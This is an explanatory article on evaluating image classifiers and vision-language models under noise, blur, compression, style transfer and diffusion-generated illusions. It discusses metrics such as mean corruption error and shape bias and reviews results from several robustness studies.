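# Testing vision models with pixel-level augmentations and diffusion-generated illusions

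## What it means to test a vision model with altered images

A vision model is a program that takes in an image and produces a label, a caption or an answer to a question about it. Developers usually test it on photographs whose correct labels they already know and measure the share it gets right. This score doesn't show what the model relied on. A model that answers "cat" may have used the animal's outline, its fur or the sofa it was lying on. To find out which, researchers alter the photographs in controlled ways and test the model again. Some alterations are simple, such as added noise. In other cases, they use an image generator to build a new scene, such as a village on a hillside whose roofs and shadows together form a face.

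In all these tests, a researcher takes an image x with a known label y, applies an alteration t to get a second image x′ = t(x), asks the model the same question about both images, and compares the answers. *The Perceptual Observatory* (Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2025) describes its test of models that read both images and text in these terms, where t can be any of 15 simple pixel operations or 15 generated restylings. Because both images come from the same photograph, the difficulty of the photograph affects both answers, so the difference between them is mostly due to t.

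Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the usual definitions for comparing a model's answers on original and altered images. For a classifier f, ordinary accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y, and corruption robustness is the probability that f(t(x)) = y, averaged over the corruptions one expects to meet. For small changes, they also defined a measure that ignores the label and counts only how often f(t(x)) = f(x). If an alteration turns fifty right answers wrong and fifty wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same, but the second measure reflects all hundred changes. Both measures are averages over alterations that were not designed to fool a particular model. Research on adversarial examples instead studies the worst case, in which an attacker searches for a tiny change that fools one given network.

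The label y must still be correct for x′, or the comparison means little. If a cat is so blurred that no person can recognize it, we learn nothing about the model's habits from a wrong answer. Careful test makers therefore also show the images to people. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people in a laboratory on distorted photographs. It used five strengths of each distortion, from one where scores were nearly perfect to one where either people or a standard vision model could only guess.

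### Classifiers, CLIP and vision-language models

An image classifier scores every category in a fixed list and returns the one with the highest score. The list most often comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories. Many of the classic results concern convolutional neural networks (CNNs), classifiers that scan an image with small filters and combine the outputs, layer by layer, into larger patterns.

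CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a long row of numbers. Training on pairs of images and captions moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of unrelated pairs further apart. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) describes this method, which is called contrastive learning. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short caption for each candidate class and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

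A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Alibaba's widely tested Qwen2.5-VL family does this. A vision encoder, initially trained in the manner of CLIP, turns patches of the image into features. A small network called a merger converts those features into the format the language model uses for words, and they enter its context like any other tokens (the units in which it handles text). Qwen2.5-VL's successor keeps the same three parts. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its merger also compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one token for the language model. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that in newer models trained on all kinds of input from the start, the part connecting the encoder to the language model is smaller or absent.

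Because a VLM has separate parts, a wrong answer has several possible sources. The encoder may have lost the relevant detail, or the detail may have reached the language model without affecting the answer. Anvekar and colleagues add that small and large versions within a family often share a nearly identical encoder, so the larger one's better score may come more from its language ability than from its vision.

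### Shape, texture and context

The shape of the cat on the sofa is its outline together with its inner contours, such as the ears, the bend of the legs and the line of the jaw. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, not only its silhouette. Texture is the surface pattern, here the fur. Technically, it is a region with stationary statistics, meaning that one patch looks much like the next. Many bottles side by side count as a texture under this definition, but a single bottle does not. Context is everything around the cat, including the sofa, the cushion and the living room.

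In an ordinary photograph the three cues agree, so ordinary photographs cannot show which one a model uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a small network was trained to separate stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images that followed the same pattern, but fell to random guessing once the objects could appear anywhere, because it had learned location, not shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller. Rules based on location, shape or pixel count all score equally well on a test set with the same regularities as the training set, and the usual practice of randomly splitting one collection into training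 and test images guarantees that both sets share those regularities.

Such a rule is called a shortcut, and many shortcuts work on real photographs. A classifier that recognises cows on grass may fail on a cow at the beach. One system that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. Models can also classify many images from texture alone. The 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues includes a network that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are far too small to contain the outline of a cat. On ImageNet, the right class was among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for a standard network of similar design. Local patterns are therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, but testing whether the standard network relies on them requires images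 in which the cues no longer agree.

### What the alterations do to an image

The simplest alterations, such as noise, blur and compression, degrade the information in an image. They leave the cat in place but make it harder to see. They weaken some cues more than others because cues differ in spatial frequency, which measures how finely brightness varies across an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The large dark shape of the cat against a pale sofa is low-frequency, and its individual hairs are high-frequency. Blur, like squinting, removes the high frequencies first, so the hairs disappear before the outline does.

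Other alterations make the cues conflict. An image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant has two defensible labels, one based on shape and one on texture. A model's shape bias is the share of shape answers among all its answers that match either label. It is hard to separate the two cues fully in such images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) directly challenges the earlier work and argues that the "texture" in these images also includes colour and pieces of local contour.

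A researcher can also change one factor, such as the background or the object's material, and hold the rest fixed. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) did this by selecting photographs rather than editing them. They trained classifiers on photographs of North American storefronts taken in 2019 with a newer camera, then tested them on sets that differed only in year, camera or country. A standard network misclassified 27.2% of matching images, 28.6% of those from the older camera and 56.7% of those from France. But French storefronts also differ in architecture and design, so changing one recorded factor can change many things in the image. Some edits are meant to change the right answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs, lists tests that change an object's colour or move it to the other side of the scene, and a model fails them if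 it repeats its old answer.

The most recent method uses text-to-image diffusion models to hide content in a scene. Developers train these models by adding varying amounts of random noise to captioned pictures and teaching a network to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with a text prompt guiding each prediction. The coarse arrangement of light and dark tends to form early, and fine detail appears later. An add-on such as ControlNet can therefore impose the arrangement from a second picture, while the prompt determines what the light and dark areas depict. Given the silhouette of a cat and the prompt "medieval village", the generator produces a village whose walls and shadows form a cat. This image also has two labels, but both are correct at once, and a VLM can give both in one answer.

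Papers in this field call such pictures illusions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for something closer to pareidolia, the human tendency to find familiar shapes in complex scenes, such as faces in clouds. The makers put the hidden shape in the image, so a viewer who sees it is right. In the classic illusions of size and brightness, the viewer is mistaken, as when two equal lines look unequal or one shade of grey looks like two. When 60 people labelled samples of the paper's images, their average accuracy was above 95% on each of its three datasets.

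### Whether an altered image is out-of-distribution

Accuracy may fall on altered images t(x) because the alteration removed the cue the model relied on, or because the images look unlike anything in the training data. In the 2018 texture study, CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. A dependence on texture could explain this result, but so could never having seen a drawing, equally well. Geirhos and colleagues therefore turned to cue-conflict images.

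Images unlike a model's training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and researchers disagree on whether noisy and blurred images count. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) count them as OOD in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, using the term for images that still have a correct category but differ statistically from the training set. That description fits the models their tests were designed for, which were trained on ImageNet. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the term the same way for VLMs, listing zoom blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation among its OOD inputs. Anvekar and colleagues instead treat noise and blur as in-distribution and only the generated illusions as OOD.

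Part of the disagreement is over what OOD means. Some researchers reserve the term for images from new categories, so in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) a blurry picture of a dog is in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, distinguish two senses. In a semantic shift, the test images come from classes absent in training. In a covariate shift, the images change but the relation between image and label stays the same. The second sense is the relevant one for comparing x with t(x). They also describe a newer usage that counts an image as OOD whenever the model gets it wrong. This usage may help in building a warning system, but it can't explain why the model made an error, because it defines OOD by the error.

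The other part is a question of fact about the training data, and the evidence favours those who no longer count noise and blur as new. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures like those in the standard corruption tests. They also measured how far test images lie from LAION in the feature space of a CLIP-trained encoder. The distance was about 40 for the standard corruptions and about 70 for their own, deliberately strange ones. These distances depend on the encoder, and comparing them doesn't set a threshold for what counts as new. Still, a web-trained model that copes well with blur may do so because it saw many blurred images in training.

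For many VLMs, nobody outside the developer can check whether an image is out of distribution (OOD). Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that most leading models come without access to their training data, and that the boundary between in-distribution and OOD is ill-defined for models with an open-ended vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier run into the same problem with a model trained on Instagram pictures. Without seeing those pictures, they could not tell whether their collection of paintings, toys and embroidery was a distribution shift for the model. Calling an image OOD for a VLM therefore usually relies on an assumption about the training data, including when the image is a hidden-shape scene.

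### Accuracy drop and chance level

The most common score is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on the altered ones. It is simple but easy to misread, because a small drop is a good result only if the model was accurate on the original images. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that a weak classifier can lose very little accuracy under corruption, while a strong one can lose a lot and still make fewer errors.

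How much there was to lose depends on the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing. With four options it is 25%; with 16 classes it is 6.25%; for free-form answers there is no fixed figure. Suppose, in an invented example with four options, that one model falls from 80% to 40% and another from 30% to 25%. The first has a drop of 40 points, the second a drop of 5, and on that score the second looks eight times as robust. But the first model started 55 points above chance and keeps 15 of them, about 27%. The second started 5 points above chance and keeps none. Written out, with c for the chance level, the share a model keeps is

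(accuracy on t(x) − c) / (accuracy on x − c).

In their 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic of agreement, to check whether people and models get the same images wrong more often than expected by chance.

The corrected share is unstable, however, when its denominator is small. On a test of 100 four-option questions, guessing yields an average score of 25% with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The second model's 30% could easily be luck, in which case its share is meaningless. The share can also be negative, because accuracy can fall below 25% if the alteration makes the model choose one wrong option especially often.

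In one task, Anvekar and colleagues gave models a face and asked them to find the same picture in a 2 × 2 grid. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model scored 25.00% with original images, 24.95% with pixel-level augmentations and 24.98% with stylised illusions. Its accuracy barely dropped under either kind of alteration, but it was already at chance (25%) on the original images.

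## Noise, blur, compression and colour changes

The pixel-level augmentations in that face-matching test are among those researchers have used on vision models for years. The spatial frequencies an operation disturbs largely determine which cue it damages most. In the formulas below, x is an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, unless stated otherwise, and x′ is the altered image.

### How the operations work

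Additive Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel:

x′ = clip(x + ξ), with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here σ is the typical size of the random number, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. *RECAP* (2026), a study of how VLMs reason about images, uses σ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2 a person sees the noise clearly but can still identify what the question is about. The noise has the same energy at every spatial frequency, while a photograph has most of its energy at low frequencies, so the noise hides fine detail first. Larger shapes stay visible because the noise averages out over many pixels. Averaging over a block of 10 × 10 pixels reduces noise with σ = 0.2 to 0.02, so a dark cat still stands out against a pale sofa, although its individual hairs do not. The noise damages texture most, and it also adds a false texture to the whole image.

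Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This is a convolution with a small grid of weights k, the kernel:

x′(p) = Σ k(q) · x(p − q), summed over all positions q in the kernel

In a Gaussian blur, the weights fall off with distance at a rate set by σ, now in pixels. The blur multiplies the contrast of a pattern with f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²). At σ = 2, hairs that repeat every 4 pixels keep 0.7% of their contrast, while shapes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 95%. As σ grows, texture therefore disappears first, then the inner contours, then the outline. Motion blur averages along a line, and defocus blur averages over a disc. Glass blur also rearranges nearby pixels to imitate frosted glass, which damages small contours in a way that averaging alone does not.

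*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of compressed VLMs, argues that a model that depends on texture should be especially sensitive to blur. It also cites a test of 84 CLIP models in which the encoder's design strongly affected how much blur reduced performance. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), the networks that training had pushed towards low frequencies were the most robust to blur. Robustness to weather effects and digital corruptions seemed to require sensitivity to a broad range of frequencies.

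A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at lower resolution. It cuts the picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and writes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It then divides each pattern's strength by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, and they grow as the quality setting Q falls. If a fine pattern has a strength of 30 and the step is 80, the result rounds to zero and the pattern vanishes from the block. Compression removes fine texture first, as blur does, but it also stops neighbouring blocks from matching at their borders, which creates false edges along an 8-pixel grid. In the settings of *RECAP*, the blocks are obvious at Q = 10, subtle at 30 and nearly invisible at 70.

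Posterisation reduces the number of levels in each colour channel. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, keeping b bits means

x′ = 2^(8−b) · floor(x / 2^(8−b))

Posterisation with b = 2 bits per channel leaves only the values 0, 64, 128 and 192. It removes faint variation at every scale, rather than in one frequency band. The soft shading on a cat's flank turns into flat patches, whose hard borders add high frequencies that weren't in the photograph. Strong outlines survive better than shading or low-contrast fur. Solarisation, a related operation, inverts every value above a threshold, which turns bright areas dark and leaves the rest unchanged.

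Colour changes mostly preserve the spatial pattern. A hue shift rotates all colours around the colour wheel by the same angle. A saturation change moves each pixel x towards or away from its grey value g according to x′ = g + s(x − g), so s = 0 gives a greyscale picture. In greyscale, an animal's fur and outline stay visible, but the model can no longer use colour to identify the object or the scene.

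A gamma shift, x′ = x^γ, changes brightness unevenly. With γ = 3, the dark tones 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.008 and 0.027, which look almost equally black, while 0.8 and 0.9 move further apart, to 0.51 and 0.73. So a black cat loses its inner contours, while a white cat gains contrast. The order of the tones doesn't change, so edges stay in place.

Lowering the contrast shrinks every pixel's distance from the average by the same factor, so all frequencies weaken by the same proportion. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) still counts contrast and fog as low-frequency corruptions, and noise as a high-frequency one, because it goes by the frequencies where the energy of the change is concentrated. For contrast, the change is a faint copy of the photograph, and photographs consist mainly of low frequencies.

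### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The classic test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG). Each corruption has five severity levels, giving 75 altered versions of every photograph. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) pointed out that the set has no occlusions, shifts or rotations, and proposed a broader one. Hendrycks and Dietterich had put small shifts and rotations into a separate set, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model's prediction changes.

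Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich didn't simply average the error rates. For each corruption c, they add up a model's error rates E over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early CNN from 2012:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] for the model / [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] for AlexNet

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

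ResNet-50 is a standard CNN with 50 layers. Under Gaussian noise, it misclassifies about 70.9% of the images on average, while AlexNet misclassifies 88.6%. ResNet-50's five error rates add up to about 354 and AlexNet's to 443, and 354 / 443 gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 80. Under JPEG compression, the averages are about 46.7% for ResNet-50 and 60.7% for AlexNet, which gives 77. ResNet-50's other corruption errors range from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur, and its mCE is 76.7.

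The values for noise and JPEG are close, even though ResNet-50 gets 53% of the JPEG images right and only 29% of the noisy ones, because dividing by AlexNet's errors removes the difference in difficulty, as intended. But the division also hides how much accuracy each network lost. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean photographs and AlexNet 43.5%, so JPEG compression raises ResNet-50's error by about 23 points and AlexNet's by only 17. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Networks became more accurate between 2012 and 2015, but no better at keeping their accuracy under corruption.

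The same paper reported lower scores for a larger network, ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. An attempt to improve ResNet-50's results by first running the images through a denoising filter instead raised its mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich suspect that the filter also smoothed away detail in images that had no noise. Networks since trained on large web collections have scored lower still, but those collections already contain similar corruptions, so a low mCE is now weaker evidence than it was in 2019 that a network can handle unfamiliar corruptions.

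### Vision-language models on 133 alterations

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied the method to VLMs. It tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, though its main comparison covers only the nine that answer directly with a letter. It used 42 operations at three severities, plus seven that are either on or off, such as a mirror flip, for a total of 133 settings. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests: 869 from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require expert knowledge and more reasoning.

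Removing the image from every model's input lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so the models got much of their MMMU-Pro score from the text alone.

Most of the alterations lowered accuracy only slightly. At low severity on MMBench, accuracy fell by one point or less in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and operation. JPEG compression at quality 20, the strongest setting, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 models. A few operations account for most of the large drops. The table gives the accuracy drop on MMBench at high severity, in percentage points, which Saxena and colleagues averaged within each model family. Shot noise is the grain that comes from light arriving in discrete particles.

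| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Solarisation | 9.0 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Among the on-off operations, turning the picture upside down lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1, mirroring by 6.9, and removing all colour by only 3.2.

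Drops on MMMU-Pro were smaller, at most 14.5 points, but images had also added less to the models' scores. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the number of points the image had added. This works like the chance correction in the previous section, with the score without an image as the floor. By this measure, heavy zoom blur removed 77.6% of the image's benefit on MMMU-Pro and 24.7% on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-4B on average scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro with altered images than with clean ones, but this hardly shows robustness, because the image had added only 7.1 points.

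Saxena and colleagues also compute an mCE on MMBench, using Gemma 3 instead of AlexNet as the baseline. Qwen3-VL-30B scores 62.9, but this can't be compared with ResNet-50's 76.7 because the baseline, task and corruptions all differ.

### Whether geometric changes hurt more than noise

Saxena and colleagues conclude that VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Upsampling and elastic distortion support this, as each lowered scores about two to six times as much as heavy shot noise in every model family. Support from the other geometric changes is less clear. Heavy shot noise lowered scores by about 8.5 points on average across the nine models, more than the mirror flip but less than the upside-down flip. Rotation, shearing and perspective changes are not among the five most harmful operations for any model on MMBench, at any severity, although the rotations go up to 30 degrees.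 Saxena and colleagues attribute 65.5% of the drops above 10 points on MMBench to spatial and resampling operations, but they count zoom blur and pixelation in this group, which ImageNet-C classifies as blur and digital effects.

Flips can also change the right answer. If a question asks which of two people is on the left, a mirror flip makes the stored answer wrong, and a model that reads the new picture correctly is marked wrong. Colour inversion does the same to questions about colour. Saxena and colleagues keep the original answers throughout and describe no check for such cases, so some part of these drops may come from incorrect stored answers rather than model errors.

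The upsampling result is also hard to interpret. Enlarging a picture loses no information, yet it caused the largest drops on MMBench, about 30 points. Shrinking pictures to 15% of their size lowered scores by only 5 to 10 points. The benchmark's description of upsampling gives only the scale (1.5, 3 or 6 times) and the word "interpolation". The code may crop the enlarged picture back to its original size, which would remove most of the scene. If the model's own preprocessing shrinks the picture again instead, a 30-point drop is surprising. Saxena and colleagues suggest that interpolation disturbs the statistics of the small patches the vision encoder reads, but they didn't test this separately.

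*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a second study from that year, found noise to be the main problem. It tested 14 models that take text, images or video, and sound on 273 questions, damaging the three channels singly and in combination. When only the visual input was damaged, noise at the strongest setting lowered scores by about 11 points on average, ranging from 3.3 for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus to 15.7 for Baichuan-Omni-1.5. Low resolution and defocus blur lowered them by about one point each. The study included no flips or elastic distortions, so its results don't contradict the large drops from those operations, but they do undercut any general claim that current models are robust to noise. Together, the two studies show that a few spatial distortions can be very damaging. They don't establish that geometric changes as a class are worse than noise, because that depends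 on the strength the researcher chooses for each.

### Severity levels have no common unit

Test designers choose the strengths for each operation separately, usually by how bad the images look, so the same severity level can be much harder for one operation than for another. Averaged over ImageNet-C's five levels, AlexNet's error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, low-severity glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. The harshest JPEG setting lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by far less.

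A higher severity level is not always harder, even within one operation. Glass blur lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high. This may be because a wider blur smooths over the scrambled pixels. Saxena and colleagues count a violation whenever a model's drop shrinks from one level to the next, and find violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Some of these are probably chance, although the paper argues that fixed random seeds rule out sampling noise. Fixed seeds make the alterations repeatable, but the questions are still a sample. At low severity on MMBench, about 1.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, which gives a typical drop a standard error of about 0.6 points. Many of the low-severity drops are no bigger than that. The glass blur pattern is more convincing because the average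 drop shrinks from low to high severity in all four model families.

One way to calibrate the strength of alterations is to use human judgement. Kang and colleagues had annotators check whether each altered image or sound was still interpretable. The annotators kept 95.6% at the mildest of four levels and 63.9% at the strongest. At the strongest level, they rejected 83% of the occluded images and 52% of those with changed brightness, but at most 12% for each of the other visual operations. Scoring only the images they kept tends to favour easier examples, which Kang and colleagues think explains some of the cases in which a damaged input seemed to help.

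Another way is to calibrate on the model. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) takes pictures that a VLM recognises and increases blur, noise, compression and downscaling together, level by level, until recognition first fails. Each picture is then degraded just enough that the model no longer recognises it, which is useful for studying what a model does when it can't see properly. Because all four operations increase together, the method can't show which one caused the failure.

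### Overlap with training

A model may also pass a test because it was trained on similar corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions and supplied four others, such as speckle noise and Gaussian blur, for development. Their rule still allows training with uniform noise, which affects much the same frequencies as the Gaussian noise in the test.

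*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* reports that training on Gaussian noise made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions in general but less robust to low-frequency ones such as fog and contrast changes. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), such training makes a network rely less on fine detail but considerably lowers its accuracy on clean images. A network trained on noise may therefore do better on blur without having seen a blurred image. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types.

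For VLMs the overlap is harder to trace because developers rarely disclose the training images. Overlap can also come from noise added to the model's internal features. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, add Gaussian noise to a VLM's image features during training, have the model recover the clean features, and then test it on ImageNet-C-style corruptions. Noise in features differs from noise in pixels, but a gain on noisy images would be less surprising than a gain on rotated ones, for example. Saxena and colleagues recommend training future VLMs on flips, elastic distortions, resampling and blur. If developers do this, those operations will no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar changes.

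### What a small drop shows about cues

If a model still labels a photograph "cat" after heavy blurring, it didn't need the fine texture of the fur for that answer. It could have relied on the outline, the animal's colour or a background object such as a sofa. The model may still have used the fur in the original photograph, and relied on other cues only once the blur removed it. A correct answer under noise supports an even weaker conclusion, because a model that has learned to tolerate noise may still be using the texture underneath.

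An alteration can show that a model didn't need a cue only under certain conditions. The model must score well above what it gets without the image, the alteration must actually remove the cue, and the drop in score must be small compared with the sampling error (on 869 questions, one point is about nine answers). JPEG compression on MMBench comes close to meeting these conditions. The image adds more than 40 points to every model's score, and compression at quality 20 removes much of the fine detail but lowers the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than a point. These models evidently didn't need that detail for most of the questions. Removing one cue at a time can't show whether they used shape instead, while several other cues still point to the same answer.

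## Style transfer and the shape-bias score

Researchers have to make two cues indicate different classes to find out which one determines a model's answer. Style transfer, the method used to make the cat with elephant skin, does this by redrawing one picture with the texture of another.

### How style transfer works

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced the standard method in 2016. It uses a CNN that has already learned to classify photographs. Each filter in a layer of this network responds wherever its pattern occurs in the picture. Let F_i(p) be the response of filter i at position p. Together, these responses record which patterns occur where, and the method uses them to describe the layout. To describe the surface, it discards the positions and keeps only how strongly each pair of filters responds in the same places:

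G_ij = Σ F_i(p) · F_j(p), summed over all positions p

This table is called the Gram matrix. Suppose one filter responds to grey and another to wrinkles. On elephant skin, both respond in the same places, so their entry in the table is large. Cutting the picture into pieces and rearranging them would destroy any outline but hardly change that entry.

To put elephant skin on a cat, a program adjusts the pixels of a new picture step by step until this sum is as small as possible:

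α Σ (F − F_cat)² + β Σ (G − G_skin)²

The first term keeps the ears and legs where they were in the cat photograph. The second spreads grey wrinkles over the whole picture, and the weights α and β set the balance between the two. The two terms only approximate shape and texture. A filter that responds to a curved edge also contributes to the Gram matrix, so pieces of contour can pass from the texture picture into the result.

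### Cue-conflict images and Stylized-ImageNet

For their texture study, Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 object photographs with white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, clock and bottle. They added 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while for manufactured objects, which often have no distinctive surface, they were pictures filled with many copies of the object. The team replaced any source image that one or more of four CNNs misclassified, so that a wrong answer on a combined image would not be due to a source image the networks couldn't recognise.

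The sources allow 7,680 combinations, but the team made only 1,280 cue-conflict images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these images, the shape and texture categories are the same, so 1,200 contain a real conflict.

The same study introduced Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the surface of a randomly chosen painting. Optimising each picture separately would have taken far too long for a collection of this size, so the team used a faster method called AdaIN. It takes the responses c of each filter to the photograph and gives them the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same filter's responses s to the painting:

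c′ = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

A second network then turns the adjusted responses back into a picture. The paintings come from a pool of 79,434 and don't belong to any ImageNet class, so each picture has only one correct label, and its surface texture doesn't help identify it.

A standard ResNet-50's top-five accuracy is only 16.4% on the stylised images, down from 92.9% on ordinary ImageNet. Some of this loss must come from how different the stylised images are from the photographs it was trained on. The images still contain enough information to identify the object, since a ResNet-50 trained on them reaches 79.0%. Small patches do not contain enough, since the network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reaches only 10.0% even after training on the stylised images, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet.

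### The score and the original results

Written as a formula, the shape-bias score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Ten people saw each cue-conflict image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The participants' shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" wasn't among its top three predictions.

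The result held for a deeper, a wider and a more compact network, and for one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. Two more groups of people saw the same images with different instructions. The group told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had, while the group told to go by texture still showed a substantial shape bias, so people evidently find it hard to ignore an outline.

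These networks date from 2012 to 2016, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Most newer vision encoders are transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others, so they could combine distant parts of an outline from the first layer on. Yet transformers trained only on ImageNet don't score much higher than the old CNNs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured scores of 27% and 34% for two sizes of the standard vision transformer, and 21% and 24% for two sizes of a variant called Swin. ResNet-50 got 19% under the same scoring. The transformers had also trained with stronger augmentations, so even this small gap may not come from the architecture.

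Training on captions seems to matter more. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) gives a shape bias of about 60% for a large CLIP model. According to its literature review, the only models known to reach the human level were image generators used as classifiers.

Their own study tested VLMs from 2023 and 2024 on the cue-conflict images with two tasks. In one, the model answered the question "Which option best describes the image?" with the 16 classes as lettered options. In the other, it wrote a short caption, and a separate text model found the class name closest in meaning. With lettered options, the VLMs had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. Among models that could do both tasks, shape bias averaged 61.6% with options and 63.9% with captions. Captions matched the image's shape or texture class in 71.0% of cases, compared with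 78.9% for lettered options, partly because some captions were too general to name any class.

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that VLMs lean more towards shape than their vision encoders do, and that the language side changes how the models use visual cues. The second claim is well supported, but the first is less so. Most of the VLMs had a shape bias above 60%, the figure for the large CLIP model. But in a direct comparison of 11 VLMs with their own encoders, shape bias was higher in five and lower in six. Only four of the differences were statistically significant: rises of 4.2 and 7.4 points, and falls of 3.9 and 9.5. The average change over all 11 is close to zero. Adding a language model clearly changes the answers, but in this comparison it didn't consistently move them towards shape.

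### Steering by prompt

Users can also tell a VLM what to look for, which they can't do with a classifier. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with prompts that favour one cue, such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They also had a language model write prompts in a loop. In each round, they gave it the accuracy and shape bias from its last prompt, and it wrote a new one to push the bias further in the desired direction.

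Changing only the prompt moved the shape bias anywhere from 49% to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape, whereas people kept choosing shapes even when told not to.

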